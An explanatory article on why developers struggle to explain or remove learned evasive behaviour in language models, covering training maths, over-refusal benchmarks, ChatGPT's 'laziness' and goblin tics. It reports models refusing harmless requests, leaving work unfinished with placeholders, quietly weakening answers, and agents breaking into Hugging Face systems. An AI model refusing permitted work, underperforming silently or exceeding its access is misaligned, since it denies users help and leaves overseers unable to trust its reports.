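# Why developers may be unable to correct a language model's learned evasive behaviour, or to explain it

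## How a model comes to behave in ways nobody wrote

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on such models. They sometimes answer evasively, which here means refusing, deflecting, answering vaguely or falsely, withholding effort or concealing something when the model could have answered or done the task. Sometimes a rule that someone wrote produces the evasion, but often it results from the model's training without anyone having written such a rule. In that case, developers may be unable to remove the behaviour or explain why it occurred on a given occasion.

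Suppose a pharmacy student asks an assistant how a substance in snake venom lowers blood pressure. The question is ordinary, because scientists developed captopril, a common drug for hypertension, by studying such venom. The assistant replies, "I can't help with that." The student can't tell from this reply what caused it.

### The layers of a product

A deployed assistant has several layers, and the refusal could come from any of them. The model's output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model serves users. A system prompt usually comes before the conversation. It contains instructions from the developer or from an operator (a company or person running a product on a model somebody else trained). Separate filters may check what goes into the model and what comes out. A filter may have reacted to the mention of a toxin, or an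 operator may have written "do not discuss medicines" in the system prompt. It is also possible that nobody wrote such an instruction, and the model refuses because its training contained many refusals of questions that looked like this one.

Programmers get a little more information than the student does. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, documentation for people who build on the company's Claude models, describes three forms of refusal. When a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text, here into allowed and disallowed) stops a response, the programmer receives a machine-readable refusal code. A request that fails a validation check produces an error. When the model itself refuses, the programmer receives ordinary text, like any other answer. A refusal caused by the system prompt would presumably look the same, so programmers can tell from the format whether a filter or the model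 refused, but not whether the model was following an instruction or a habit learned in training.

The classifier codes also name a policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless work can trigger most of them. In *Would AI Lie to You?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Natalie Bidnick Andreas of the University of Texas at Austin asks for something similar across the industry: finer refusal codes and independently reviewable logs of when and why a model refuses. This seems feasible for filters, but if a refusal comes from the model's weights, a developer could log when it happened and would have little to record about why.

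Products do not always show users which layer acted. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, its classifiers sent some flagged questions to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports that the company's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log but not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested. Fortune (2026) reported that, under a provision in the model's 319-page safety document, Fable 5 would quietly weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, and that researchers and developers objected within hours of the release. Anthropic's later documentation lists a visible refusal category for help with competing AI models. The original arrangement was deliberate, but users could not have told it apart from a model that was bad at the task.

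System prompts can be just as hard to see, but xAI, the company behind Grok, let users see its prompts. In February 2025, several users found a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI co-founder confirmed to users that an employee had added the line without asking anyone. The company removed it. If the same slant had come from the model's weights, users would have had no such line to find.

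### A refusal that somebody did write

The best-known example of a hard-coded refusal is ChatGPT's inability to say the name "David Mayer", which users discovered in late November 2024. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024) describes how ChatGPT would begin an answer, delete it and display "I'm unable to produce a response". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed this to a hard-coded filter that stops the model's output before it reaches the user, and listed five other names with the same effect. One belonged to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he went to prison for bribery, and OpenAI agreed in 2023 to filter the false statements after he threatened to sue. The remaining names are usually said to belong to people who had complained of similar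 fabrications, but this is an inference, because OpenAI did not explain them. OpenAI said that one of its tools had blocked "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted the block.

Several details indicate that this refusal came from outside the model. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which gives programmers direct access to the models. The user got one of the same fixed messages whatever the context. 404 Media found that the error appeared even when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That request does not contain the forbidden name, but a correct reply would, which fits a filter that checks the output. The Wall Street Journal described the behaviour as an old-fashioned IF/THEN rule. This is a reporter's reconstruction from outside OpenAI, but it matches what users saw.

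The name block is scripted behaviour, which means that it comes from a filter, a fixed reply or an instruction that a person wrote. To correct it, OpenAI had to find the entry and take it off the list. Learned behaviour comes from the model's trained weights, and no programmer wrote it as a rule.

Some filters are trained rather than built from lists, which somewhat blurs the line between filters and learned behaviour. Anthropic trained the biology classifier for Fable 5, so the classifier's mistakes are learned. At launch the company set it to block almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff later rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, consulted experts, produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, biology questions then went to the weaker model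 about 85% less often. The company acknowledges that some false alarms remain. The repair was practical partly because the classifier is a separate component with one narrow job, and Anthropic could retrain it without changing Fable 5.

### How training sets the weights

A model begins as a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications, with random numbers for weights. In the first stage of training, a program feeds it passages from books, websites and computer code and has it predict each next word (strictly, each next token, which may be a fragment of a word). The model assigns a probability to every candidate. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability *p* it gave to the word that actually came next:

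error = −ln *p*

If the model gave the right word a probability of 0.02, the error is about 3.9; at 0.5 it is about 0.7. The program then calculates, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it is not yet an assistant. If it is given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as in an exam paper, instead of an answer.

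Post-training turns the model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, people write or select example conversations, and the program applies the same kind of step to make the example answers more probable. Some of those answers are refusals. The examples imply a border between requests to answer and requests to decline, but none specifies it, and training produces weights that roughly fit the examples. If the examples include many refused questions about poisons, the model may wrongly refuse the student's question about venom.

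In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and people or a reward model (a model trained on human or AI judgements) score them. The program adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. According to Bidnick Andreas, if raters consistently mark certain kinds of reply as unhelpful or problematic, the model learns to avoid similar ones. Nobody specifies what counts as similar. If the scoring penalises a harmful answer much more than a needless refusal, training will push the model towards refusing.

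Many developers publish long documents on how their models should behave. According to *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), a grader, usually another AI, checks the model's actions against this "spec" or "constitution", and training rewards actions that conform. The document therefore shapes the model's weights through the grader's scores, but the finished model does not look up its answers in the text. Pachocki considers the method very effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends on which situations training covered and on how the model generalises from them. His example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The agents kept to the boundary against manipulating people but crossed others, acting against values they had been taught in different settings.

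This is why there is no line of code to delete. The code that runs a trained model is fairly short and contains nothing about toxins, politics or refusals. It performs the same kinds of multiplication whether the model answers the student or refuses. The results of those multiplications differ, and they depend on an immense number of training steps, with later steps altering what earlier ones had done. Training produces no record linking a given refusal to the examples that led to it.

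Pachocki says AI is "grown more than designed". He describes a model as, to a first approximation, the product of one straightforward optimisation step repeated on a vast amount of computing power. He adds that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that developers are much less able to design specific behaviours than they are with ordinary software. Pachocki's phrase is only partly accurate, since developers influence a model's behaviour by choosing the data, the graders and the rules, but they find out only afterwards what behaviour those choices produced.

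### What correcting a model can mean

"Correcting" covers at least five different measures, and the people involved with a model do not all have access to the same ones.

| Measure | What changes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | The system prompt; the weights stay the same | The developer, an operator, or a person who downloaded the weights |
| Filter | A separate check on input or output; the weights stay the same | The developer, an operator, or a person who downloaded the weights |
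| Roll back | The product returns to an earlier set of weights | The developer; an operator while the developer still offers the old version; a downloader who has the old file |
| Retrain | New examples or new scores move the weights | The developer; a downloader with enough computing power; an operator only where the developer offers this as a service |
| Edit | Someone alters chosen weights directly, without a new round of training | The developer or a downloader |

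Operators can do the least to correct evasive behaviour. When a Claude classifier declines a legitimate request, Anthropic advises operators to retry on another Claude model or, for one category, to reword the prompt and contact support if that fails. An operator facing a learned refusal can likewise rephrase, add instructions or switch models, but cannot access the model's weights.

Some developers publish their models' weights as files that anyone may copy and run on their own machines. If such a developer later finds an unwanted behaviour, it can publish a corrected version and urge people to switch, but it cannot recall or alter the copies already downloaded. The developer's own filters run on its servers, so they do not restrain a model running elsewhere. Downloaders who prefer the original behaviour can also train a correction back out.

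The five measures also differ in whether they suppress a behaviour or remove it. Suppression makes the behaviour rarer in the conditions tested, but the model can still produce it. Removal changes the model so that the behaviour does not return under new prompts, further training or compression. Compression here mostly means quantisation, which changes every weight slightly by storing it at lower precision, so that the model needs less memory and computation to run.

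Instructions and filters can only suppress a behaviour, because they don't change the weights that produce it. The filter on Brian Hood's name, for example, only kept ChatGPT from displaying a false story about him. Rolling back to an earlier version removes a behaviour if that version never had it, but also loses every improvement made since. Retraining and editing might either suppress a behaviour or remove it, and developers can only find out which by testing. A single reappearance shows that the behaviour was merely suppressed, whereas a thousand clean results show only that it did not appear in those trials. Any claim of removal is therefore provisional, and its strength depends on the range of conditions tested.

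### Readable numbers without an explanation

A developer who knew exactly which weights produced the refusal of the student's venom question could perhaps change those and leave the rest. Anyone who has the file can print every weight, but the values don't show which ones produce refusals. A weight of 0.0137, for example, would be used when the model refuses the venom question, and also when it translates a poem or corrects a spreadsheet formula. The black-box problem is that people can read every weight and still be unable to say why the model gave an answer.

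Researchers learn more from activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular text. The weights are the same for every text, but the activations differ. At each stage of a large model, they form a list of several thousand numbers. A single entry in the list seldom has one clear meaning either. The usual explanation is that a model represents many more properties of text than the list has entries, so it uses a combination of entries for each property and reuses the same entries for many properties.

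Researchers therefore look for patterns across the whole list. To find one for French, a researcher could record the activations for a hundred French passages and a hundred English ones, average each group, and subtract the English average from the French one. The result is called a direction, a pattern across many activations that tracks one property. To measure how strongly a new text shows that property, the researcher multiplies each of the text's activations by the matching entry in the direction and adds up the products. Some directions track whether a model is about to refuse. Adding or subtracting a direction while the model runs, a technique called steering, can change what the model does.

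A feature is a pattern inside a model that researchers have isolated and labelled with a meaning people can understand. Typically an automated method proposes many candidate patterns, and researchers look at the texts that activate each one most strongly and write a label such as "poisons". The label is an interpretation, and it may fit the texts they examined but miss other things that activate the same pattern.

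Google DeepMind, which has released a large open set of such tools, calls them "a microscope" for looking inside models, according to Axios. Pachocki is more reserved. He compares the work to neuroscience and says researchers can discover small mechanisms inside the system, but "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand". He has unusual access to these models, but the essay offers no measurement to support his judgement. His view still allows for partial explanations. A researcher studying the student's question might find that a "poisons" feature was strongly active just before the refusal, and might even get an answer by weakening it, but still be unable to say why the same feature, equally active on another question, had not led to a refusal there. OpenAI's main approach to monitoring its models has been to read the reasoning they write out before answering, which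 Pachocki says is becoming less reliable.

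## The assistant that refused harmless requests

Refusing the venom question is an example of over-refusal, declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Developers have struggled with over-refusal since the early chat assistants. In one case in 2022, researchers at Anthropic worked out fairly well where the habit had come from.

### Raters who preferred evasion

Anthropic trained its experimental assistants on the choices of crowdworkers, who talked with a model and picked one of two possible replies. For some of the data, they judged which reply was more helpful. For the rest, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and compared the replies for harm. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that many of the models trained early in the project gave the same exaggerated response to every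 remotely sensitive question. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) add in *Constitutional AI* that a model could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request.

Bai and colleagues trace these refusals to the crowdworkers, who rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. "I can't answer that" harms nobody, so it will win most comparisons that are only about harm. Anthropic made the problem worse by having workers mark the more harmful reply in each pair, which taught the model what to avoid but showed it little of what a good reply to a hostile user would look like. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help only partly solved the problem.

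Constitutional AI was a more thorough attempt. The researchers wanted an assistant that would still decline unethical requests but engage with the user and explain its objections. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles about harm and used it in two stages of training.

In the first stage, the researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It often complied. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to criticise its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrite the answer. The rewritten answer called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. They repeated the criticism and rewriting four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

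The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage produced two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chose the better one according to one of the principles. These choices replaced the crowdworkers' judgements about harm, but humans still judged helpfulness. The researchers trained a reward model on both sets of judgements and used its scores to train the assistant.

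Crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than the earlier ones, with little loss of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues describe it as "virtually never evasive" and illustrate this with sample answers. Part of the measured improvement comes from a change in the instructions. For the new comparisons, Anthropic told the workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, and the researchers believe that this lowered the older assistants' scores. Those assistants had learned to give the kind of replies that raters rewarded before the standard changed.

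Rather than repair the evasive assistant, Anthropic fine-tuned a model that had only learned to predict text and had never learned evasiveness from raters. This worked well, but it doesn't show that anyone could have removed the evasiveness from the old assistant's weights.

### How a small preference becomes a strong habit

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model that training started with. Without it, the model can end up producing strange text that happens to score well. The program therefore looks for the answer probabilities π that maximise the average of

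r(x,y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y is a possible answer, r is the reward, π_ref is the starting model's probability for that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, which means that this expression has the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β )

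The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a model answers a sensitive question evasively 5% of the time and directly 95% of the time, so the odds of evasion are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The evasive answer earns 1 more unit of reward than the direct one, and β is 0.25. The odds then grow by a factor of exp(1/0.25), or about 55, to 2.87, which is a probability of about 74%.

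The evasive answer can have a reward advantage of 1 without raters feeling strongly about it. Developers commonly train reward models so that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's. If d is 1, raters choose the evasive answer in about 73% of comparisons. Even if they choose it in only 60%, d is about 0.41, and evasion rises from 5% to 21%.

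Bai and colleagues had a related problem with one version of their method, in which the model that compared answers wrote out its reasoning first and then chose with near certainty. Training on those choices made the assistant's responses more extreme. Results improved when the researchers kept each recorded preference between 40% and 60%, which in the formula limits the difference in reward between the two answers to about 0.41.

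Now suppose the developer notices the evasion and reverses the reward, so that the evasive answer earns 1 unit less than the direct one. Starting again from 5%, the odds of an evasive answer shrink by a factor of 55 and the probability falls to about 0.1%. The model would still give around a thousand evasive answers to a million such questions. A bigger penalty lowers the probability further, but in this idealised case no finite penalty can reduce it to zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always above zero.

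Real training differs from the formula in several ways, some of which make correction harder. It uses sampled answers, and an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears only about once in a thousand samples, so the program can seldom penalise it. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a model uses the same weights for all of them. A habit can therefore spread to requests that weren't in the training data, like the venom question. A correction can spread too, but developers can't rely on that.

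The reward is also only an estimate of what people want. When Bai and colleagues trained their new assistant for too long, it became overly harsh towards some users and told many others, "you are valid, valued, and cared for", a new stock response in place of the one they had removed. Rewording the principles to discourage over-reaction seemed to help. The formula describes only how often a model gives an answer, not how its network represents refusal internally.

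### Measuring over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures over-refusal with 250 handwritten requests that look dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a Python process, which is a routine way to stop a computer program. It also includes 200 unsafe requests with similar wording, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2 flatly refused more than a third of the harmless requests with its default system prompt, and considerably fewer without it. Removing the prompt, which an operator can do, therefore eliminated only some of the over-refusal.

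Developers can easily train a model to pass a test of 250 published questions. In *OR-Bench*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, Cui, Chiang and colleagues used language models to generate about 80,000 borderline requests. They tested more than two dozen models and found that models that refused more toxic requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. In making their models more cautious about toxic requests, most developers had apparently also made them too cautious about harmless ones. Someone still has to decide which requests count as harmless, and reasonable people will disagree about questions on viruses or software vulnerabilities.

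### Safe completions

OpenAI changed its approach to refusals with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of the old approach with two requests to o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Both asked for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise, but refused to help with the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". It had learned to judge the user's apparent intention, which depends heavily on phrasing, so it could refuse an innocent user and help a malicious one who worded the request more carefully.

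In safe-completion training, the reward depends on the answer. One reward model scores its safety *s* from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness *h* from 0 to 1, and the program multiplies them:

r = h · s

A full answer to a dangerous question might have a helpfulness score of *h* = 1 and a safety score of *s* = 0, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal has *s* = 1 but perhaps only *h* = 0.1, so its reward is 0.1. An answer that explains the general principles and leaves out the dangerous details might get 0.7. A refusal also scores higher on helpfulness if it gives reasons and suggests something useful instead. With this scoring, OpenAI had removed much of the incentive for bare refusals.

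The company also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. Under the old policy, a model refused requests that too closely resembled requests for criminal advice. The new test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not instructions for stealing a car.

To isolate the effect of the new training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in that training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, though the two differ in many other ways. People outside the company then judged pairs of answers to 2,000 ChatGPT requests on illicit subjects, some of them harmless, without knowing which model had written each answer.

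| Models compared | Answers judged safe | Answers judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Smaller model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers judged some pairs equally helpful, so the percentages for each pair do not add up to 100.

OpenAI also had a model grade answers to about 9,000 ChatGPT requests. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points where the user's purpose was unclear and by 10 where it was malicious. On a separate set of 620 requests related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

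These results are good, but the helpfulness figures are limited evidence about over-refusal. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4, where a bare refusal scores 1. On harmless requests the gain was small, though statistically significant. OpenAI's grader leaned towards labelling requests malicious, so some of the requests behind the large gain may have been legitimate. OpenAI ran the evaluation itself, and the paper reports average helpfulness rather than the share of harmless requests that each model refused.

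Safe completions also make some answers more evasive. GPT-5 declined to give the firework details that o3 had provided, and instead suggested consulting the manufacturer's data and a licensed professional. That answer is worse for a user who is a licensed professional, although GPT-5 did say what it was withholding and why. *ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly aims to steer models towards explaining their refusals and offering alternatives, while still refusing the requests they should.

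### Refusing too much or too little

OpenAI's figures suggest that better training can reduce both kinds of error at once. For any given model or filter, however, developers still have to choose how suspicious a request must be before the system refuses it. Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate system stops will be harmless. If 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly stops 2% of the others will block 95 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones. Making the filter less sensitive lets through many of those 1,998, but also more of the harmful requests.

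Anthropic said it set a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, blocking more harmless requests so that it could be more confident of stopping harmful ones. In June 2026 the US government blocked the model's distribution after reports of a way to bypass its cybersecurity safeguards. When Anthropic redeployed the model, it warned that a new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

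Openness about refusals can also have a drawback. Anthropic at first hid the safeguard that weakened Fable 5's help with AI development. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it for gaps, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false alarms. Anthropic concluded that hiding the safeguard had been "the wrong tradeoff".

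### The defenders at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an attacker broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff wanted to use language models to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' "safety guardrails" blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

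The disclosure of 16 July named no commercial model. In a longer report on 27 July, the company identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said that they "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI said that it had been testing the attacking models under looser limits, with "reduced cyber refusals".

Hugging Face's disclosure does not establish whether the refusals came from the models' weights or from filters. It says that the guardrails "blocked" requests, which suggests a filter, but people also use "guardrails" for trained caution. It later says that the models "refused", which is no clearer. Anthropic had filters that could have done this. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes a system that automatically blocks requests suggesting high-risk activity, such as writing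 ransomware or copying out data on a large scale, and the log of a real intrusion could easily look like such a request. But Anthropic also trains the models themselves for safety, and both layers may have been involved.

GLM-5.2's success also doesn't show whether the model's weights or the provider's filters blocked the requests, because Hugging Face changed the weights and escaped the filters at the same time by switching to it. The format of the replies from Anthropic's servers would be better evidence, but the disclosure includes none of those replies. A filter is the more likely explanation for at least some of the blocked requests, but this is an inference.

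The remedy depends on whether the refusal comes from a filter or from the model's weights. An exemption can relax a filter for one customer, but if the refusal comes from the weights, that customer would need a differently trained model. Anthropic offers verified security professionals fewer interruptions from its cyber safeguards, and in October 2026 it expanded this programme from one level of access to three. Hugging Face told the providers about the problem and said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). He called for defenders to have the same capabilities as attackers through open models, which are also his company's business.

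## Two unwanted habits in ChatGPT: unfinished work and goblins

In late 2023, many ChatGPT users complained about a kind of evasion that was easier to miss than a refusal. GPT-4 would accept a task, do part of it and leave the rest to them. When asked for a program, it might write the first line of a function and then a comment such as "implement method here" in place of the code. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School tested GPT-4 and found, according to CIO Dive, that it could still do the tasks but tended to hand them back to the user. Users called this "laziness", and OpenAI adopted the word.

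### A habit without a published cause

On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) responded from ChatGPT's account on X that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the laziness was not intentional, and that staff were "looking into fixing it". One user asked how a model could start behaving differently if nobody had changed it. In a follow-up quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI said it did not mean that the model had "somehow changed itself". It explained that a new version may do worse on only some prompts, and that customers and employees may take a long time to notice. If this explanation is right, the habit was already in the weights on 11 November, and complaints accumulated as more people ran into it.

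OpenAI had tested the model before release. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* quotes the company's description of this testing, which included trials with real users. But the company also said that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably, including in how they refuse requests.

Users proposed their own causes, and the most popular was a winter break. ChatGPT's system prompt includes the date, and people write less in December, so the model may have learned to do the same. This would at least explain how fixed weights could produce different behaviour in a different month. A developer, Rob Lynch, tested the idea by giving GPT-4 Turbo, the version released that November, the same coding task 477 times with a May date and 477 times with a December date. He reported average lengths of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December,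 a difference of 5%. According to his statistical test, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in four million tries if the date made no difference.

DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected to Lynch's test because it assumes normally distributed lengths, which these were not. He found no significant difference with a more suitable test. This objection is not decisive, because with almost 500 answers in each group, Lynch's test should be fairly reliable even when lengths are not normally distributed. A more serious problem is that Arawjo could not reproduce the result with 240 answers, according to a post quoted by Science Times (2023). An effect as large as Lynch's would probably have shown up in a sample of that size.

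Even if the effect was real, an answer that is 5% shorter is very different from a program missing its main function. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will be ‘much less lazy’ in future* adds that the models did not immediately return to normal in January.

Other explanations concerned money. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* pointed out that shorter answers save OpenAI computing costs, which would be a motive but isn't evidence that the company acted on it. The Decoder mentioned a hypothesis that OpenAI had made GPT-4 Turbo cheaper by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and that some abilities had been lost as a result. The hypothesis was unconfirmed, and it was meant to explain why the model solved fewer coding problems, which could happen without any laziness.

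### Measuring unfinished code

The developer of Aider, an open-source tool that edits code with language models, built a test for the habit. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes the test's 89 tasks, in which the model has to move a function from one part of a large file to another. The code already exists, so the model mostly has to copy it. An automatic check then counts the elements of the function in its new place, and the count is too low if the model has replaced some of the code with a comment.

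GPT-4 Turbo passed only 20% of the tasks with the editing format that Aider had been using, and left placeholder comments in 12 tasks. The developer then had the model write its changes as "unified diffs", a standard format in which plus and minus signs mark added and deleted lines. The score rose to 61%, and the model left placeholder comments in only 4 tasks. Other failures, such as edits that produce invalid code, also lower the score, so the drop in placeholder comments is better evidence about laziness than the rise in the score.

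The developer suggests that the model writes more rigorously in this format because the reader of a diff is usually a program, whereas a person can follow an informal note. This explanation is a guess, but the improvement required no change to the weights. An operator could suppress the habit by instruction in this way without knowing what had caused it.

Users had been telling ChatGPT that they had no fingers and so needed it to write out the whole text. Aider's developer tried a prompt saying that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was afraid of truncated code. The prompt lowered scores with both formats.

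These results suggest that the habit lies in the model's weights. Aider used the model through OpenAI's API, so ChatGPT's own system prompt can't have caused the missing code. A filter is an unlikely cause too, because filters block text and do not write placeholder comments. However, Aider's instructions clearly affected how often the habit appeared.

### The replacement models

OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (25 January 2024) announced a new version of GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI said the model completed tasks such as code generation more thoroughly and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". The announcement did not say what had caused the problem, what OpenAI had changed in training or how much the model had improved.

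Aider's developer ran the 89 tasks on the new model straight away. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the new model did better than the November model with the old editing format but worse with unified diffs, and that it seemed lazier overall. An operator might therefore have seen the model improve or get worse, depending on the format.

On 4 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). He was talking about ChatGPT rather than the API, so Aider's results do not directly contradict him. But the habit persisted in the model family. In April, OpenAI released another version, which scored 34% on the same tasks. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) calls this version the laziest of the GPT-4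 Turbo models "by a significant margin". Aider kept the November model, which had prompted the complaints, as its default.

OpenAI did not identify a cause in any of its statements from December to February. It may have found one and kept it private. Outsiders could see only that the company had replaced the model's weights twice and that the habit was still measurable after both changes.

### The goblins

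OpenAI's models later began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. This habit is not evasive, since a user who asks about a fault in a program and is told there is a "little goblin" in it still gets an answer. The case is useful here because OpenAI traced the habit through its training records and published its findings in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Developers rarely give so much detail about how a particular behaviour arose.

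OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked how often it used certain phrases. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

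The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke the figures down by personality, which ChatGPT users could choose at the time. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT. The mentions should have been spread more evenly if the model had simply picked up an internet fashion.

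The Nerdy personality had its own system prompt, which told the model to be playful with language and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. The prompt could explain some of the mentions of goblins, but not why they had become more common from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that the increase came from training models to follow such personality instructions.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning, setting those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" against answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, it tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words. The figure measures how widespread the preference was, not how strong, but even a modest difference in reward can make a habit much more common, as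 it did with the evasive assistants of 2022.

This explained the goblins under Nerdy, but a third of the mentions came from conversations without it. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions under Nerdy tripled from 2% of answers to 6%, mentions elsewhere might triple from 0.1% to 0.3%. The reward applied only under Nerdy, but the model uses the same weights for every conversation. Training had apparently changed those weights in a way that also affected conversations without the prompt.

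OpenAI also describes how the habit could reinforce itself. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some of the highly scored answers mention goblins, training on them makes the model mention goblins more often, and more goblins end up in the next set of examples. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also showed that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become similar tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

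OpenAI directly measured that goblin mentions were concentrated under Nerdy and that the reward favoured them, but it inferred the spread to other conversations from two rates that rose together. Some other change in training could have raised both. Training the same model again without the Nerdy reward and counting mentions of goblins would be a firmer test, but the published account includes no such experiment. The account also doesn't explain why a reward meant for nerdiness favoured goblins over, say, references to chess. The inference is still plausible, and OpenAI words it cautiously.

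### A repair that came too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. This removed the prompt that most often triggered the habit but did not change the model's weights. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing the creature words. Both measures address the cause if OpenAI identified it correctly.

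GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees who tried it in Codex noticed the goblins at once. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 for a unicorn drawn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Counting the word "goblin" would miss that drawing, and so would searching the training data for the word to filter it out.

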